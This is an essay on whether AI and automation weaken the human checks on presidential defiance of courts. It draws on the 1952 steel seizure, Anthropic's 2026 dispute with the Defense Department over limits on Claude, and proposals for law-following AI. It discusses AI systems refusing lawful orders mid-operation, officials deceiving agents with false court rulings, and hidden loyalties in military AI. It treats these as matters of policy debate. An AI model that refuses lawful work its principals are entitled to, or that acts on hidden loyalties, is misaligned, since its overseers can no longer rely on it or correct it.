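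Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has a similar worry. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behavior the company wants Claude to have. It notes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to help them, including soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens. If AI replaces those people, a check on power may disappear, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as some of those people would have.

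Truman announced the seizure openly and gave the mills back when he lost in court, so it was not a coup. It is still a good test of the argument, because the records show who had to cooperate and when. After the ruling on 2 June, he could probably have kept the workers but not the managers, so he had little to gain from breaking his promise to obey the Court. Automation could give a future president more to gain from defying a ruling by reducing the cooperation needed to carry out an order.

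### Steel in 1952 and now

American mills made about 105 million tons of raw steel in 1951 and about 93 million in 1952, the year of the strike. In recent years they have made close to 90 million tons a year with roughly 85,000 employees, while 560,000 people went on strike in 1952. The two counts do not cover exactly the same jobs, but the drop in workers is far too large for that to explain. If 85,000 people each work 2,000 hours a year, a ton of steel takes about two hours of labor. John Stephens of US Steel put the figure at 20 hours in 1952, though his estimate may include work that mills now buy from contractors.

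Ordinary machinery accounts for most of the fall in the number of workers needed to make steel. Electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap and need no coke ovens or blast furnaces, now make about 70 percent of American steel. In 2017 the steelmaker Voestalpine opened a mill in Donawitz, Austria, that could roll half a million tons of wire a year with about 14 people on the floor, not counting those who bring in the steel and ship the wire.

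AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have so far been more useful in offices than on mill floors. In late 2026 they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can handle much of a company's ordering, accounting and correspondence, but they cannot reline a furnace. AI may therefore replace much of the managers' work while the mills still need maintenance crews.

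AI that could replace unwilling staff would have helped Truman in 1952, because the steel companies' managers opposed him while the workers supported him. If Charles Sawyer had had AI agents to schedule production, buy scrap, bill customers and pay wages at 70 companies, he could have offered the steelworkers their raise after the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure, and kept running the mills without Benjamin Fairless and the other company presidents. He would still have needed the companies' records and their foremen, though the foremen might have stayed for the pay. The workers could still have stopped him by striking, as they did on 29 April, but they would have had little reason to while he was paying them more than the companies would.

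### Mills with managers and no workers

If the mills of 1952 had needed managers but no workers, Truman would have had no reason to seize them, because there would have been no union contract to expire and no strike to prevent. Most of the quarrel over prices would also have disappeared, since it was mainly about who would pay for a raise.

The owners could have created a different emergency by refusing to make steel for defense at the controlled price. Section 18 covered such refusals, so a statute would have supported Truman's seizure, and the justices who ruled against him would have had little reason to object.

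Truman would still have had to find people to run the mills. The War Department had done this for ten Montgomery Ward stores and one shell plant during the Second World War. An automated mill might need only a few dozen people. They would be easier to replace than the staff of a 1952 mill, but replacing them at most of the country's mills at once would still be hard.

If the mills could have run without workers, the steelworkers would have lost their power to stop production. That power had won them a raise, and they could also have used it to make a seizure fail. Strikes would have been impossible, but there would also have been half a million fewer people who could refuse an unlawful order.

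### Mills that need neither

If the mills needed neither workers nor managers, a president might still want them, perhaps to decide who gets steel or what it costs. Instead of telegrams from company presidents agreeing to serve, he would need access to the control systems, which a few technicians or a software supplier could give him. If he then kept the mills after the Supreme Court ruled against him, there would be no walkout to stop production.

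Judges could still try to punish the official who gave the machines their instructions, but Nicholas Parrillo found that higher courts have blocked nearly every fine and jail term against federal officials. Judge Pine's injunction also covered anyone who knowingly helped Sawyer, and for an automated mill that could mean the electric utility, the software supplier, the scrap dealers and the bank. Judges have had more success in fining private organizations, such as the miners' union in 1946. Automation would thus leave the decision to refuse with a handful of suppliers instead of half a million employees, and both judges and presidents can put pressure on a small group of companies more easily.

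Customers would also have had reason to hesitate. The rightful owner can usually sue anyone who buys goods from a seller with no right to them, so a carmaker that bought the steel might have had to pay for it twice. The military used only a small share of the country's carbon steel in 1952, so a president would have needed private customers for the rest. He could have promised to cover their losses, but he would have needed money from Congress to keep that promise.

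If the mills needed no workers, Congress's control of money would matter less than it did in 1952. A mill with no payroll would have fewer bills and could pay for power and scrap out of its sales. Federal law requires officials to deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury and to spend only what Congress has appropriated. A president who was already defying the Supreme Court might ignore that law too, and Congress would then have to consider impeachment.

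The electric utility could act fastest. An arc furnace uses roughly 400 kilowatt-hours to melt a ton of scrap, and a utility can cut off a mill from its control room. Most steel in 1952 came from open-hearth furnaces, which burned fuel and could have kept running until it ran out, so a modern mill is easier to stop this way. The president could send soldiers to the utility, but he would need its engineers to restore the power unless machines had replaced them too. Automating one industry is therefore not enough, and Davidson and his co-authors are worried about systems that could replace people across the government and armed forces.

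Chipmakers have much less immediate influence, because they can refuse to sell new chips but the installed ones keep working for years. A software supplier can stop a mill that rents its software over the internet by ending the service, but it may be able to do nothing if the government runs its own copy.

### When Anthropic refused the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, clashed over the limits on military use of Claude. The facts below come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and most are undisputed.

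American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the department told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

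On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created in 2010 for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

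Truman's officials had found Title II of the Defense Production Act too slow, and Congress let it lapse in 1953. The act still lets a president make companies put defense orders first, but no court has decided whether a president can use it to make an AI company drop limits on how customers use its model.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, and the government carried out the other threat. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and said the company would keep serving the department for up to six months. On 4 March, the day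 Anthropic received the formal letter, the official who had written the case against it emailed Amodei about a possible contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

Civilian agencies obeyed Trump quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that same Friday, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Defense Department took more than seven months. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department had nearly finished. It had stopped using Claude by 5 October, missing its target by more than a month because the model was built into many systems, according to a BBC report summarized in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). One of these systems was Maven, a data platform that the software company Palantir runs. The department meanwhile expanded its work with Google,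 xAI and OpenAI. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but he has an interest in saying so, since Palantir had to make the change work.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the administration's views on AI and had denied it a fair process. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

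On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the other law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained AI models shutting down and making military operations fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

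On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials agrees, warning that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case. Almost nine months after Trump's directive, the court had not yet done so, whereas the Supreme Court decided the steel case in 55 days.

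The government-wide ban is blocked for now, but the Defense Department may keep Anthropic out of its systems under the law that the Washington court considered. When that court ruled, the department had nearly finished replacing Claude.

Anthropic's refusal delayed the department but did not stop it from getting AI on the terms it wanted. Hegseth had other suppliers ready, whereas in 1952 Sawyer could not have replaced the managers of 70 steel companies. Just as Nixon needed only one official willing to dismiss Archibald Cox, a president needs only one AI company willing to sell to him. Anthropic also could not have enforced its limits, which existed only in the contract. Lin found that the company could not see what the department asked Claude to do, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If an automated steel mill ran on such a model, the supplier could not obey a judge's order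 to turn the model off.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A refusal that developers train into a model applies wherever the model is used. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit their users. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which analyzes the proposal, explains that it is based on the law of agency, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. Those rules assume that agents have their own duty to obey the law, which keeps employers from profiting by having others break it. An AI agent with no such duty would carry out illegal orders that a human employee might refuse.

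A law-following agent would have done little to stop the seizure. On 8 April 1952 no court had ruled on it, and three of the nine justices eventually thought it lawful. The agent would probably have done what Fairless did and run the mills while the judges decided. The ruling on 2 June made the law clear. If the agent had stopped taking Sawyer's instructions that afternoon, defying the Court would have been as useless to the administration as it was with human managers.

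Other court orders are harder to interpret. An agent would have had to know that the appeals court suspended Pine's injunction a day after his ruling. In March 2025 it would have had to choose between Judge Boasberg's spoken order and his less explicit written one. When an order is in doubt, the agent should do nothing that a court cannot undo. That rule would have kept the men on the planes after they landed in El Salvador. The Supreme Court followed much the same principle in May 1952, when it left Sawyer in possession of the mills but barred him from raising wages.

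An official could also deceive the agent, since he would control much of the information it received. He might falsely tell it that a higher court had granted a stay. The steelworkers heard of Pine's ruling within minutes and would have been hard to fool, but a program on a closed government network could not check what it was told against the radio or a union president. Courts could sign their orders electronically so that the agent could verify them, if it had access to the court's records.

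The law may not suit machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, and that lawmakers did not write them for billions of small decisions by AI agents. For criminal contempt, for example, a judge has to find that somebody willfully disobeyed a court order. If thousands of agents each did a small part of a forbidden job, it might be hard to show that any person willfully disobeyed.

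A president can replace a model trained to refuse, just as he can replace a company or an official who refuses. Training models to refuse would still be useful if every leading developer did it, because the president would then have to build his own system or retrain someone else's. Either would take time and skilled people, some of whom might refuse or tell Congress.

### Who decides what the AI refuses

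Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, calls this treatment of conscientious objection the most striking feature of their document. People normally reserve conscientious objection for soldiers, doctors and others whose consciences they respect.

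Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by asking how someone gained it, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and whether they are using it openly. Truman would have done well on the last two. He announced the seizure on the air and accepted that Congress or the Court could end it. The justices disagreed about whether he had gained the mills by a proper process. A model using this test could reasonably have helped him in April and refused in June, but another model, or the same one with different training, could reasonably have refused in April.

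Critics ask what gives a company the authority to make such choices. A Lawfare article raises this question about the word "constitution," which normally describes a document with public authority. Anthropic wrote this one and can change it. It covers only the company's general-purpose models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialized models do not fully fit it.

The administration objected more sharply, with Hegseth accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. Joel Thayer, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the government, made a more careful version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that follows when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control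 over lawful military uses. Amodei had himself written that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

Lin found that Anthropic could not have switched Claude off during an operation, but that answers only part of this concern. A model trained to refuse certain requests might still do so in the middle of an operation without any action by Anthropic, and the majority in Washington cited Claude's built-in restrictions as a reason to think it could be unreliable. Anyone who wants AI to refuse unlawful orders has to accept that it will sometimes refuse lawful ones, as soldiers and officials do, though an AI may make the same mistake everywhere at once.

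Congress could leave less to the developer's judgment with a narrower rule, requiring AI systems that carry out government orders to stop when a court with authority over the matter tells them to. Nobody would have to decide what counts as an illegitimate concentration of power. The rule would have applied in the steel case on 2 June. It would not help against a president who acted before any court ruled, or who removed the rule from his own systems.

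Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no single company or person controls all of it. That would make it harder for one supplier to build in secret loyalties. But it also makes a supplier's justified refusal less effective, unless the others refuse too. Hegseth could replace Claude within months because other suppliers were available.

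### Records a judge could check

Software can also make it easier to obey a court. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude across the agency within hours of Trump's post, and it could carry out a judge's order just as fast. The customs agency used new software to refund the tariffs. In an automated mill, a judge could order the government to return control to the owners and ask for the system's log to see whether the government had complied.

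A log would have been useful for the El Salvador flights. More than a year after the planes landed, Boasberg was still trying to find out who had known what. If a machine had handled the transfer, its records might have contained every instruction, with the time and the name of the person who gave it. Those records would have narrowed the dispute, though they could not have shown what Noem or her lawyers privately believed about the order.

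The record helps only if a judge can get it. The government fought Boasberg's inquiry partly by arguing that it intruded on high-level deliberations, and it could make the same objection to a log. It could also keep the log badly or not at all, as the 18½-minute gap in one of Nixon's tapes suggests. Congress or a court would have to require the records in advance and make sure someone outside the executive branch gets a copy.

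Faster software also speeds up disobedience to the courts. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that machines working properly "are not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law". But that law is whatever rules the machine's makers gave it. If they build in a president's orders and leave out the courts', the machine will reliably carry out the president's orders even when a court has blocked them.

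### Presidents who needed few people

The best objection to this argument is that some presidents obeyed courts when hardly anyone could have stopped them from refusing. Nixon did so when the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over his tapes, and George W. Bush did so when it ruled against his military commissions.

Still, every official who resisted needed only a small group to do so, and the president obeyed the two rulings that would have taken a great many people to defy, those on the steel mills and the tariffs. This pattern fits the idea that defiance is unlikely when it needs many people and merely possible when it needs few, though the rank of the court may matter more. Automation would create more disputes in which a few people are enough to defy a ruling.

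Duty, political consequences and the hope of winning another way would still restrain a president. None of these depends directly on workers, and senators could still vote against him. But some of them depend on people who witness what officials do. The public learned how officials had treated Boasberg's order partly because those officials had to involve lawyers who disagreed with them, such as Erez Reuveni. Nixon had to reckon with Fred Buzhardt, who had heard the June recording. If an AI system under Nixon's control had reviewed the tapes instead, there would have been no such witness, and others could have learned what was on them only from a record that a court could demand.
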